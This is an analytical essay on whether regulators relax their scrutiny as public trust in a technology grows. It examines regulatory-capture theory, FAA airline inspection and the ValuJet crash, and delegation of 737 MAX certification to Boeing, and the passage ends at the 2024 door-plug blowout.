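# Does public oversight of a technology weaken once people trust it?

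## The claim that oversight decays with success, and how to test it

Public oversight of technology is the work of inspectorates, licensing agencies and other outside bodies that examine a product or an industry and can act when they find it unsafe. Governments usually set up such bodies when a technology is new or has just hurt people. Many people believe that regulators watch a new technology closely at first, then relax once it has proved itself and the public accepts it. Airline inspection, aircraft certification, prescription drugs, the internet, genetic engineering and nuclear power have histories long enough to test that belief. Artificial intelligence has a much shorter history of public oversight, which began in earnest only around 2023.

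The strongest version of the claim is that good oversight erodes its own support, even when officials are diligent and honest, and that this happens faster the better the oversight works. On this view, an agency that does its job well prevents accidents, and people who see no accidents conclude that the technology is safe and stop asking their representatives about it. A legislature short of money then finds inspections easy to cut, because nobody can point to the crash or poisoning that last year's inspections prevented, while companies can say exactly how much those inspections cost them. Well-built systems seldom fail right away, so the cut does no visible harm for some years, and the lack of accidents seems to prove that the inspections were unnecessary.

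The argument combines two separate claims, that scrutiny falls further than risk does and that trust causes the fall. If an agency lost half its inspectors in a budget crisis while public trust in the technology did not rise, that would support the first claim but not the second.

### Terms

An oversight institution is a body outside the developer or operator with a duty to examine a technology and the power to report on it or restrict it. The term includes a public accident board that can only publish its findings, but not an airline's own safety department, however good it is.

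Atrophy is a loss of an overseer's capacity, activity or independence without a matching fall in risk to justify it. Justified relaxation is a reduction in scrutiny because evidence showed that the risk was lower than people had feared. Suppose an inspectorate that checks every factory boiler once a year switches to checking every two years. The change is justified relaxation if the inspectorate made it because tests on thousands of boilers showed that a new alloy cracks far more slowly than the old one, but it is atrophy if the inspectorate made it because the legislature cut its travel budget.

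The hard case is an inspectorate that inspects less often because no boiler has burst lately. A clean record under yearly inspection is evidence that boilers are safe when inspected every year, but much weaker evidence that they would be safe if inspected every two years. Better grounds for the change would come from places that already inspect less often, from knowledge of how boilers fail, or from a reversible trial in a few plants.

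Public trust is willingness to rely on a technology, or on those who run it, without checking. The trust people report in surveys can differ from what their use of a technology suggests, since people also use things they distrust when they have no alternative. Trust also differs from inattention, because someone who has never thought about boilers has not decided that they are safe.

### Bernstein's life cycle

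The best-known scholarly version of the claim appears in Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). The book is about the American regulatory commissions, the multi-member bodies that Congress had placed outside the ordinary government departments. The oldest, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), had regulated railroads since 1887. Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, described a commission's "life cycle" in four stages.

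In gestation, groups with a grievance against an industry organize and press for a law. The law is usually vague, so the new commissioners have to work out what their job is. In youth, they open cases on their own initiative and try new methods, partly to earn the respect of a public that is still watching. Maturity begins as people forget why the commission was founded. Without an interested public behind it, the commission struggles to keep its funding unless the industry speaks up for it. The commissioners spend their energy fighting legislative committees, and the daily work becomes routine. In old age, the commission protects the status quo in the industry. Cases pile up, and its shrinking budget can't cover the staff needed to clear them. This stage can last indefinitely. The cycle starts again when the legislature creates a new agency or gives the old one new duties.

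In Bernstein's life cycle, political support moves a commission from each stage to the next, and trust plays little part. The public loses interest in the railroads, which doesn't mean it has decided they have become honest. Many of his commissions also dealt with prices and competition more than with danger, so the life cycle is at best loosely related to the modern belief that oversight of a technology weakens once people trust it.

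The economist Barry Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, complained that the theory lacked a mechanism. Bernstein wrote of a "vigorous youth" and a "hardening of the arteries," but this biological language left open how politics outside a commission changed its decisions. Weingast argued that if commissions decay because they lose support, then decay is only one of several possible paths. A commission whose supporters come back should recover, and one that an industry set up for its own benefit should change course once the public takes an interest.

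Paul Sabatier, in *Social movements and regulatory agencies* (1975), also started from Bernstein's suggestion that decay begins when the constituency behind regulation fades. Sabatier used case studies to ask when an agency will try to build its own group of supporters, and when those supporters can keep monitoring it and prevent slippage after the wider public has lost interest. If they sometimes can, an agency can stay effective without general public attention.

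### The early tests

Some history supports Bernstein. The economist George Stigler had shown that in the 1920s and 1930s the ICC protected the carriers it already regulated from competition by trucks, and he took this as evidence that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Weingast pointed out that the ICC was by then thirty to forty years old. Studies of its first years suggest that farmers gained, because rates for short hauls fell. Air fares controlled by another federal board were close to those on comparable unregulated routes in the late 1940s, and a gap opened only a decade later. In both cases the benefits shifted over time from customers to the industry, much as the life cycle predicts.

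In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein surveyed the literature on regulation and found few facts about what agencies did. He observed that writers had "freely generalized" that industries were good at capturing their regulators, meaning that they used their influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and toward their own. This claim had gained credence "partly by repetition," while scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of an industry's influence on its agency. He also warned that connecting what an agency did with the condition of the industry it regulated could be extremely difficult. His criticism also applies to his own life-cycle theory, though he did not single it out.

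The same essay treated safety regulation as a special case. Its goal is clearer and more widely accepted than that of, say, rate-setting, and regulators and companies agree more closely on the public interest because no company wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. That should make safety agencies less prone to the decay Bernstein had described in 1955. It should also make the decay harder to spot, since it is hard to tell from outside whether a regulator and a company get along because they share an aim or because they have grown too close.

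Meier and Plumlee (1978) tested the aging idea directly in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*. They followed eight regulatory agencies over their entire lifetimes and examined three things that should change with age if the theory is right: political support, relations with the regulated industry, and rigidity. Older agencies had not necessarily lost support, and they had not become more captured by industry or more rigid. Eight agencies is a small sample, but studying whole lifetimes is the right approach, because a snapshot of an old agency cannot show whether it was ever better. The result weakens the idea that age itself brings decay. However, an agency can grow old while the public still fears the thing it regulates, so the study left the effect of trust untested.

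Weingast looked for decay in congressional budgets. He started from the courts' requirement that an agency support its decisions with substantial evidence. An organized industry gives the agency evidence for its own position, but the unorganized public submits nothing, so an agency that means to rule against the industry must pay for its own research and analysis. Congress can therefore make an agency depend on the industry by underfunding analysis, without changing the law. If the life cycle were right, funding for analysis should do well at first and then decline steadily, with no late recovery.

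The antitrust work of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, declined in the late 1960s and then recovered. Between 1966 and 1970 its antitrust appropriations grew by about 2 percent a year, less than inflation, and the antitrust share of its budget fell from 48 percent in 1965 to 32 percent in 1970. Spending on the labeling of furs and textiles, which did consumers little good, doubled over the same years. In 1969 the American Bar Association and a group led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published harsh reports on the agency, and a reorganization followed. From 1972 to 1976 antitrust appropriations grew by 27 percent a year, more than the 16 percent the FTC had requested. The agency also largely stopped its old practice of settling matters with promises of good behavior, accepting 511 "assurances of voluntary compliance" from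 firms in 1969 and one in 1974.

Weingast found an even sharper jump at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after Congress strengthened control over new drugs in 1962. Appropriations for evaluating drugs grew by 20 percent a year in the five years before the law and by 69 percent a year in the five years after it. He thought the pattern across five regulatory fields favored what he called political cycles, in which an agency serves the public while voters care about the issue, drifts toward serving the industry when they lose interest, and can return to serving the public when they care again.

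Weingast called his results tentative, and not all of his case studies fit his model. The FDA's budget changed as the model predicted, but economists of the time mostly concluded that the 1962 law had left consumers worse off on balance by holding back new drugs. Weingast conceded that none of the theories he was comparing could explain that. Budgets show what legislators wanted, which may differ from what the public got.

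The sample is also a problem, because Weingast deliberately chose agencies that were new or recently revived. He chose them because Congress does most to shape a budget at those moments. Revived agencies are enough to disprove a theory that rules out revival, but they can't show how many other agencies declined and never recovered. And since Bernstein had allowed for a restart after new legislation, the FTC's revival counts more against a strict one-way life cycle than against his account as a whole.

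### Capacity, activity and independence

Anyone who claims that oversight has weakened has to specify in what respect. One is capacity, which means staff, money and expertise. Meier's *Measuring Organizational Power* combined resources and autonomy to measure the power of 127 federal agencies. Raw budgets are a poor guide to capacity. The FTC's antitrust budget, for example, rose every year on average but bought less. Workload matters too, since an inspectorate with the same staff and twice as many factories to inspect has in effect shrunk. Expertise is harder to count than budgets or workload, because an agency can keep its headcount but lose the few people who understood a new design.

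Activity is what the overseer does with its capacity, such as inspections, reviews and enforcement. Sabatier (1977), in *Regulatory Policy-Making*, proposed questions for comparing activity across very different agencies. Does the agency approve applications as submitted, or does it attach conditions and sometimes refuse? How often does it grant exemptions, and who bears the burden of proof? When a firm will not comply, does the agency keep negotiating indefinitely or go to court? The answers place an agency on a scale from de facto self-regulation to aggressive control.

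Independence depends on who produces the evidence and who decides. An agency can have a large staff and conduct many reviews, yet get every test result from the company under review. Weingast's argument about the courts explains why independence also depends partly on capacity. An agency that cannot afford its own analysis has to choose among the options that organized interests give it. Complaints from the losing side are a poor measure of independence. Drawing on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, Susan Webb Yackee argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) that participants who don't get what they want from a rule are more likely to call the process captured. Moss and Carpenter, who treat capture as a matter of degree, also argue that the evidence for the more extreme older accounts of capture has not held up well.

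Different measures of oversight can give conflicting results, and so can two readings of the same measure. After 1962, the FDA's spending on field inspection and enforcement grew by 17 percent a year, but its share of the agency's budget fell from 62 percent to about 41 percent because spending on drug evaluation grew much faster. The share alone could suggest that the FDA was cutting back on inspection and enforcement.

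### Two traps

Investigators who look for weak oversight after a disaster usually find some, so a collection of such cases exaggerates how often trust leads to decay. Suppose 100 agencies each oversee a technology that the public has come to trust, and 20 let their inspections slide while 80 do not. Disasters then occur at five of the 20 (25 percent) and two of the 80 (2.5 percent). A scholar who studies only the seven disasters would find that oversight had decayed in five of them, or 71 percent, although the true rate among all 100 agencies is 20 percent. The scholar would correctly conclude that weak inspection is dangerous but would greatly overestimate how common it is.

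The literature on regulation has long had this problem. Sabatier complained that many case studies focused so heavily on an agency's alleged failings that readers should doubt both their descriptions and their proposed remedies. He also complained that most covered only a few decisions within a single agency. One of his examples was a 1970 report on federal air pollution policy by a team of mostly law students. It attacked Congress and the responsible agency at length without acknowledging that aggressive regulation had had almost no organized support. Weingast's work has the same problem to some extent, because much of his account of a weak FTC in the 1960s comes from the Bar Association's critical report.

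The remedy is to include technologies that people came to trust and that did not end in catastrophe, along with some whose overseers grew stronger. The internet and genetic engineering are useful cases because neither has a regulatory history centered on disasters like air crashes or reactor accidents. A handful of well-known fields is still not a random sample, so studying them can show that decay happens, how it happens, and that it is avoidable, but not how often it happens.

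Less scrutiny, or none, does not always mean that oversight has decayed. Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, argued that most observers misread the absence of congressional hearings and investigations. Committees control budgets and influence appointments, so agencies tend to stay within the limits that committees have signaled. Hearings take time and resources, and legislators save them for agencies that have strayed. A committee that holds no hearings may therefore still control its agency. But a committee might also hold no hearings because the agency is serving an industry the committee wants to please, so the absence of hearings can't show whether oversight is working or has decayed.

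Low counts of enforcement cases are just as ambiguous, because an effective regulator may rarely need to go to court. Bernstein noted in 1961 that the program then licensing vaccines and serums at the National Institutes of Health had produced little or no litigation. But he thought it tended to be more effective than the FDA, in part because it dealt with a small number of manufacturers at the point of production, while the FDA had to regulate thousands of firms further down the supply chain.

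### What would refute the claim

The claim fails in any field where trust rose and the overseer's capacity, activity and independence kept pace with the remaining risk. One such field is enough to show that decay is avoidable, though it would take several to show that decay is not the rule. The claim also fails where scrutiny fell because good evidence had shown that the danger was smaller than people feared, and the later record confirmed it.

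Oversight may decay for reasons other than trust, and the timing of the decay can show this. If inspector numbers fell before the public came to trust a technology, or fell just as fast for technologies the public still feared, then something other than trust caused the decline, and budget politics and industry pressure would be the first explanations to check. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a case in which trust rises, nobody learns anything new about the risk, the overseer then loses staff or powers, and those who made the cuts give the good safety record as their reason.

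## Airline safety inspection after the deregulation of 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of domestic fares and routes, which the Civil Aeronautics Board had exercised. It did not change the duties of the safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline still had to pass an FAA inspection of its whole operation before it could carry passengers, and FAA inspectors still had to check its aircraft, maintenance, training and crews periodically afterward.

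The Act could still affect safety indirectly, and an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives arguments in both directions. Airlines had bought safer aircraft since 1978, especially jets. But airlines with protected fares may have kept their standards above the FAA's minimum, and price competition could erode that margin. Safety would then depend more on the minimum and on the inspectors who enforced it. Congress worried in 1978 that there would be too few inspectors. Section 107 of the Act required the FAA to assess its staffing needs every year and report the results.

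### Inspectors and their workload

The number of scheduled airlines rose from about 250 in 1978 to about 325 in 1985, according to *Aviation Safety* (1987), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Because of budget limits, the FAA cut its inspector positions by about 15 percent, from 1,748 in 1981 to 1,494 in 1983. Late in 1983 the head of the FAA planned to cut another 77, but the Secretary of Transportation reversed the policy in February 1984, and the number began to rise. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) reported about 2,500 inspectors.

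| | 1978 | 1985 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled airline aircraft | 3,640 | 4,470 | 7,300 |
| FAA inspectors | 1,580 | 1,610 | 2,500 |
| Aircraft per inspector | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The ratio is rough, because the first two columns count authorized positions and because the same inspectors also covered private planes, flight schools and repair shops. Still, it suggests that each inspector's load grew by about a fifth in the first seven years and then held fairly steady.

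The FAA had no evidence of its own to justify the cuts of the early 1980s, though someone could defend them because flying was getting safer. GAO found that the agency did not collect data on which inspections its staff performed or what they found. The agency had thrown out its 1975 staffing standards as unrealistic and did not replace them until 1985. Local managers, under pressure from the industry, mostly put certifying new airlines ahead of inspecting existing ones. Inspection also recovered more slowly than staff numbers did, because the more than 700 inspectors the FAA had to hire in 1986 and 1987 each needed two to four years to become fully effective.

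Deregulation also changed where inspectors had to look. Traditional airlines repaired their own planes at their own bases, often close to the local FAA office. Many of the new low-cost carriers hired outside companies for repairs, sometimes in several states. A 1984 FAA study found that airlines with safety deficiencies tended to share certain traits, including rapid expansion and a large amount of contracted maintenance or training. In 1987 GAO urged the FAA to direct more inspections to airlines with such traits. In 1992 GAO told Congress that the FAA still distributed its inspections mainly by fleet size.

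GAO found that from 1990 to 1994, airlines in their first five years had 8.1 safety incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.4 for established airlines. Their accident rate was also higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.36, although that was based on only 13 accidents. About half of the new airlines had no incidents. FAA offices inspected the large new airlines about three times as often as the large established ones, but they did not consistently give more attention to the airlines with the worst records.

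### ValuJet

ValuJet Airlines, a low-fare carrier based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two used DC-9s and eight flights a day. It had 22 aircraft by the end of 1994 and 52 by May 1996. The fullest account of what followed is *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates crashes. ValuJet's former head of operations told the board's investigators that in 1994 the airline was adding planes "as fast as we could get them."

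ValuJet contracted with 21 outside maintenance companies. Three of them did its heavy maintenance, the long overhauls in which mechanics take much of a plane apart. One of these, SabreTech in Miami, relied on temporary workers. Of the 587 people who logged hours on three ValuJet planes there in early 1996, 442 came from outside staffing firms.

The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors to keep up with ValuJet. The regional office refused, because its staffing model showed that Atlanta might already have too many. The model did not include how fast an airline was growing. The inspector in charge of ValuJet's flight operations later testified that he had seen no legal basis for asking the airline to slow down.

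Weakening oversight is hard to see in the number of inspections. FAA staff carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between its certification and the crash, and special teams examined the airline in 1994 and 1995. But neither team visited the companies that did the heavy maintenance, and the FAA maintenance inspector assigned to ValuJet never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He started one in January 1996 but left after two or three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. A different FAA inspector visited SabreTech about once a week, but he was also responsible for 20 other repair stations and several aircraft operators. The FAA's database also did not link a contractor's faults to the airlines it worked for.

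On February 14, 1996, maintenance specialists at FAA headquarters finished a review of ValuJet's record. They counted 46 violations since 1993, 20 of them still open, and noted that FAA staff had not inspected the airline's program for checking aircraft structures in 1994 or 1995. Their first recommendation was that the FAA consider an immediate recertification, which would have required ValuJet to prove again that it was fit to fly. A staff member passed the main concerns to the Atlanta office, but neither that office nor ValuJet saw the report itself until after the crash. The manager responsible for the report said he had given a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had not known it existed.

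The Atlanta office did act on its worries, beginning a 120-day special inspection of ValuJet on February 22. A week later it wrote to ValuJet that the airline seemed to lack a structure to handle its growth. It then stopped ValuJet from adding aircraft or airports without approval. By May 1 inspectors had carried out 306 inspections under the program, but none at SabreTech or the other heavy-maintenance contractors.

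On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after taking off from Miami and crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes into the flight, killing all 110 people on board. Its forward cargo hold contained five boxes of chemical oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks. The reaction that produces the oxygen also gives off intense heat. SabreTech workers had removed the generators from other ValuJet planes and signed paperwork falsely stating that they had fitted safety caps.

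The board named three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly. ValuJet had failed to oversee its contract maintenance. The FAA had failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D cargo holds, the type on the DC-9. The contributing factors the board listed included the FAA's weak monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance and the agency's inadequate response to earlier fires involving oxygen generators.

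### The cargo hold

The third cause had little to do with deregulation. A class D hold had neither a smoke detector nor an extinguisher. Its designers relied on a tight, fire-resistant lining to starve a fire of oxygen, which fails if the cargo itself produces oxygen. Any airline could fly with such holds, and Delta Air Lines had received the ValuJet plane new in 1969, nine years before deregulation.

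After a fire on a Saudi airliner killed 301 people in 1980, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to review cargo holds. In 1986 the FAA set stricter tests for the linings of the holds but did not require fire detectors. In 1988 a badly packed shipment of hydrogen peroxide started a fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet, which landed safely with a hot, soft cabin floor. The board then asked for both detectors and extinguishers. The FAA refused in August 1993 because the equipment would cost the industry more than $350 million and failed the government's cost-benefit test. It also said the equipment would give little protection against a severe fire caused by an illegal shipment of powerful oxidizers.

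This decision fits the idea that success weakens oversight better than the staff cuts do. A cost-benefit test usually values a safety rule by the deaths it is expected to prevent, and when fatal fires are rare, an estimate based on past deaths is small. That can be a good reason not to buy expensive equipment, unless the estimate leaves out a known way for a rare disaster to happen. The board complained that the FAA had not considered the effect of hazardous cargo when it chose better linings over detectors.

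The FAA's hazardous-materials inspections also fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995. The official in charge attributed the fall in 1995 to staff downsizing and growing demands for security work.

### Assurances, the grounding and the return

After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña and FAA Administrator David Hinson insisted that ValuJet was safe. The department's inspector general, Mary Schiavo, publicly disagreed. Representative Bud Shuster said at a House Subcommittee on Aviation hearing (*Aviation Safety*, 1996) that Hinson had repeated the assurance in his office on June 11. On June 17, after a 30-day intensive inspection, the FAA announced that ValuJet would stop flying. ValuJet signed a formal order the next day and agreed to pay $2 million toward the cost of the investigation.

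Of the 34 incidents that the FAA cited in the order, at least 13 happened before the crash. Shuster asked why the agency had not grounded the airline six months earlier if it was unsafe. But he also suspected that officials had grounded it for political reasons, over problems common to most airlines. The special inspection does not fully settle the matter. It produced 412 findings about the condition and maintenance of ValuJet's aircraft, but it ran until mid-June, so part of that evidence was new. Inspectors examined some of the contractors only after the crash, and found untrained staff, missing instructions and out-of-date check sheets.

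The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate on August 29, 1996, and flights resumed on September 30. The airline had to retrain its pilots and maintenance staff, use far fewer contractors and restart with at most 15 planes, down from 51 in June.

### The FAA's double duty

Many critics blamed the FAA's founding law, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which required the agency both to regulate aviation for safety and to promote the industry's growth. The day after the grounding, Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission. In *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the former FAA inspector Martha Lunken writes that Congress amended the law in October 1996, removing language about "promoting" aviation and adding provisions on safety.

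Promotion had been government policy. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*, Peña boasted less than three weeks before the crash that his department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and had an office to help applicants. But this was the policy of the FAA's parent department, so rewording the FAA's charter could not end it. Shuster called the promotion issue a red herring because the law had always put safety first. It is difficult to trace any particular failure at ValuJet to the charter's promotional clause. A regulator without that clause could still have relied on a staffing model that did not account for growth, or lost track of a warning inside its headquarters.

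### How far the reforms went

On June 18, 1996, the FAA announced a 90-day review of its own inspections. The review ended in September with 31 recommendations, and its leaders expected most to be in force within three to six months. Eighteen months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998) listed nine as complete. Twelve of the other 22 were behind schedule, nine of them by a year or more. The FAA reopened four recommendations that managers had wrongly declared complete.

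The completed items brought some real changes. The FAA had hired 146 more inspectors, and airlines now had to list their main maintenance contractors and audit each one on site. The largest item, a system to plan inspections around each airline's risks, took much longer. The FAA had underestimated the work and decided to redesign its whole inspection method instead of patching the old one. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) reported that the new system covered 16 airlines by 2005. Another 99 passenger airlines, which carried about 200 million people in 2004, were still outside it.

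The FAA had more trouble making inspections independent than restoring the number of inspectors. It sometimes sent teams from other regions to inspect an airline, but the local office that normally supervised the airline decided which of their findings to accept. When one of these teams inspected ValuJet again after the airline resumed flying, the Atlanta office did not substantiate 60 of the team's 106 findings, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *National Aviation Safety Inspection Program* (1999). Some of those 60 were poorly supported or already fixed. But in one case, a team member had copied a logbook page that lacked a required inspector's signature. The airline later produced the same page with the signature, and the Atlanta office closed the case. The auditors compared the two copies, and the FAA then established that the man who signed for the work, which was done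 in Mississippi, had been in Atlanta at the time.

The same auditors warned that the FAA had stopped scheduling these outside reviews for the ten major airlines under its new system. That system was meant to strengthen oversight but had no comparable independent check.

### What happened to safety

Flying kept getting safer throughout this period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measure risk as the chance of dying per passenger boarding. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, they found that the worldwide risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 750,000 in 1978–87, 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–97, 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–17 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. In the two safest groups of countries, which include the United States, the risk in 2018–22 was about 1 in 80 million.

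The series shows no break after 1978, but worldwide numbers are a weak test of an American law. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) described a less impressive American trend, with the accident rate roughly constant over the previous two decades. Both trends can be true because the official definition of an accident covers everything from a crash with no survivors to a single broken bone, so deaths can fall while minor accidents do not. Barnett credits the long improvement to better technology, training and the work of the FAA and the accident board, though his study was not designed to separate their effects.

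The economist Nancy Rose tested the fear that struggling airlines would skimp on safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher accident and incident rates, particularly at smaller carriers. Deregulation could therefore plausibly make flying more dangerous by putting airlines under financial pressure. But in a review, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), Rose found no sign that airline safety as a whole had declined since 1978, so other improvements outweighed any harm from that pressure.

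Barnett and Reig Torra's figures end before some recent disasters. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (2026), 420 people died in airline accidents worldwide that year, compared with an average of 276 a year in the most recent decade. More than half of the 420 died in one Air India crash, and the number of fatal accidents was slightly below average, so the year is not evidence of a new trend. Flight Safety Foundation nevertheless warned in its *2025 Safety Report* (2026) that traffic and complexity were growing faster than the systems that manage them, and that past reliability was no longer a reason to assume it would continue.

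On this record, deregulation weakened safety oversight for a time, but there is no good evidence that it made flying more dangerous overall. The Act gave inspectors more airlines and more scattered maintenance to cover, and the government cut their numbers as that work grew. The accident figures cannot rule out that safety might have improved faster with better inspection. Public trust in flying explains little of the decline in oversight, since officials attributed the cuts to budgets and competing duties, and staffing had begun to recover long before the ValuJet crash alarmed the public.

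## Aircraft certification delegated to Boeing, 2009 to 2026

The FAA has to approve a new kind of plane before airlines can fly it, and the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. This practice, known as delegation, mainly threatens the FAA's independence, whereas the inspector shortages of the early 1980s reduced its capacity.

The FAA gives two main kinds of approval. A type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms, at the end of production, that a particular plane is safe to operate. Boeing's 737 MAX has had problems with both design and production. Two planes crashed after software in the approved design pushed their noses down, and a panel blew out of a third because factory workers had left out its bolts.

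### How delegation works

The FAA's program for delegating its work to companies, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), began in 2009. The program was meant to standardize the FAA's oversight of such companies and ease the agency's workload, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Boeing's ODA unit consists of Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA. They inspect planes, issue airworthiness certificates, decide what to do about parts that do not match the approved design, and check whether new designs comply with FAA rules.

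Boeing selects and pays the members of the unit. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and dealt with them directly, but under ODA it approved the company's procedures and left the choice of people to the company. The unit works separately from the rest of Boeing (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*), and FAA staff supervise it. At the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees held delegated authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

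There is a good case for delegation. The engineers who best understand a new flight-control computer usually work for the company building it, and a government agency would struggle to hire enough of them. Final assembly of the 737 and the 787 also involves more than 6,800 separate manufacturing processes, more than any plausible number of federal inspectors could watch.

The people checking Boeing depend on the company for their pay and promotion, which is an obvious weakness. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the unit members who responded reported undue pressure. A 2021 federal audit, quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent."

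### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, by amending an existing approval. The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board.

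Both planes had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, so they tended to lift the nose in some steep maneuvers. MCAS countered this by automatically moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

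The FAA had passed much of the responsibility for checking the MAX's design to Boeing. A certification plan sets out how a company will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. Early in the program, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans to Boeing's unit. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic." The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

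Boeing also played down how new MCAS was. In 2013 its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. FAA officials responsible for pilot training, who did not know about the change, then let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

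The committee found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own engineers' objections to a design. On the MAX, engineers worried that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cables that move the rudder. Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical so late in the program, and FAA managers accepted the existing cables. On the 787, Boeing removed a lightning-protection feature from the wings and built about 40 planes that way before it had FAA approval. FAA engineers rejected the change, and managers overruled them.

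In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MCAS problem could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The FAA still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, a decision that concealment by Boeing cannot explain. The Ethiopian crash happened three months after the estimate.

The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But federal auditors independently reached a similar conclusion about the MCAS software. They found that the FAA did not fully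 understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, even though the agency and Boeing had both followed the established certification process.

The auditors also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models. Of the findings about the MAX, this comes closest to the idea that success weakens scrutiny. The 737 had been in service for half a century, and Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as little changed, so an unfamiliar system could get less attention than it would have in a completely new plane. However, the investigators mainly blamed the failure on production pressure, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. They did not attribute it to public confidence in the 737.

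### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Congress kept delegation but tried to make it more independent. The FAA had to approve each new member of an ODA unit who worked on aircraft design. It also had to check assumptions about how pilots would behave before delegating decisions on critical new design features. Companies had to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law introduced penalties for managers who interfered with unit members and required an expert panel to review how manufacturers were using delegation.

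Another provision barred the FAA from approving a new airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked one and had not been approved by the deadline. Congress exempted them and in return required Boeing to add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. There was a technical argument for the exemption, since pilots who switch between MAX variants benefit from similar cockpits. But Congress granted it only two years after passing the law, with two delayed products at stake.

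Enforcing the rules on interference was slow. The FAA did not issue instructions to companies until September 2022, and Boeing took more than nine months after that to put the reporting requirements into effect. The time Boeing took to tell the FAA about an allegation that someone had pressured a unit member then fell from almost six months on average to no more than seven days. The FAA was slow to close the allegations it received. Of 34 that the DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed, the agency had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days.

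### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel tore away from the left side of the cabin. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

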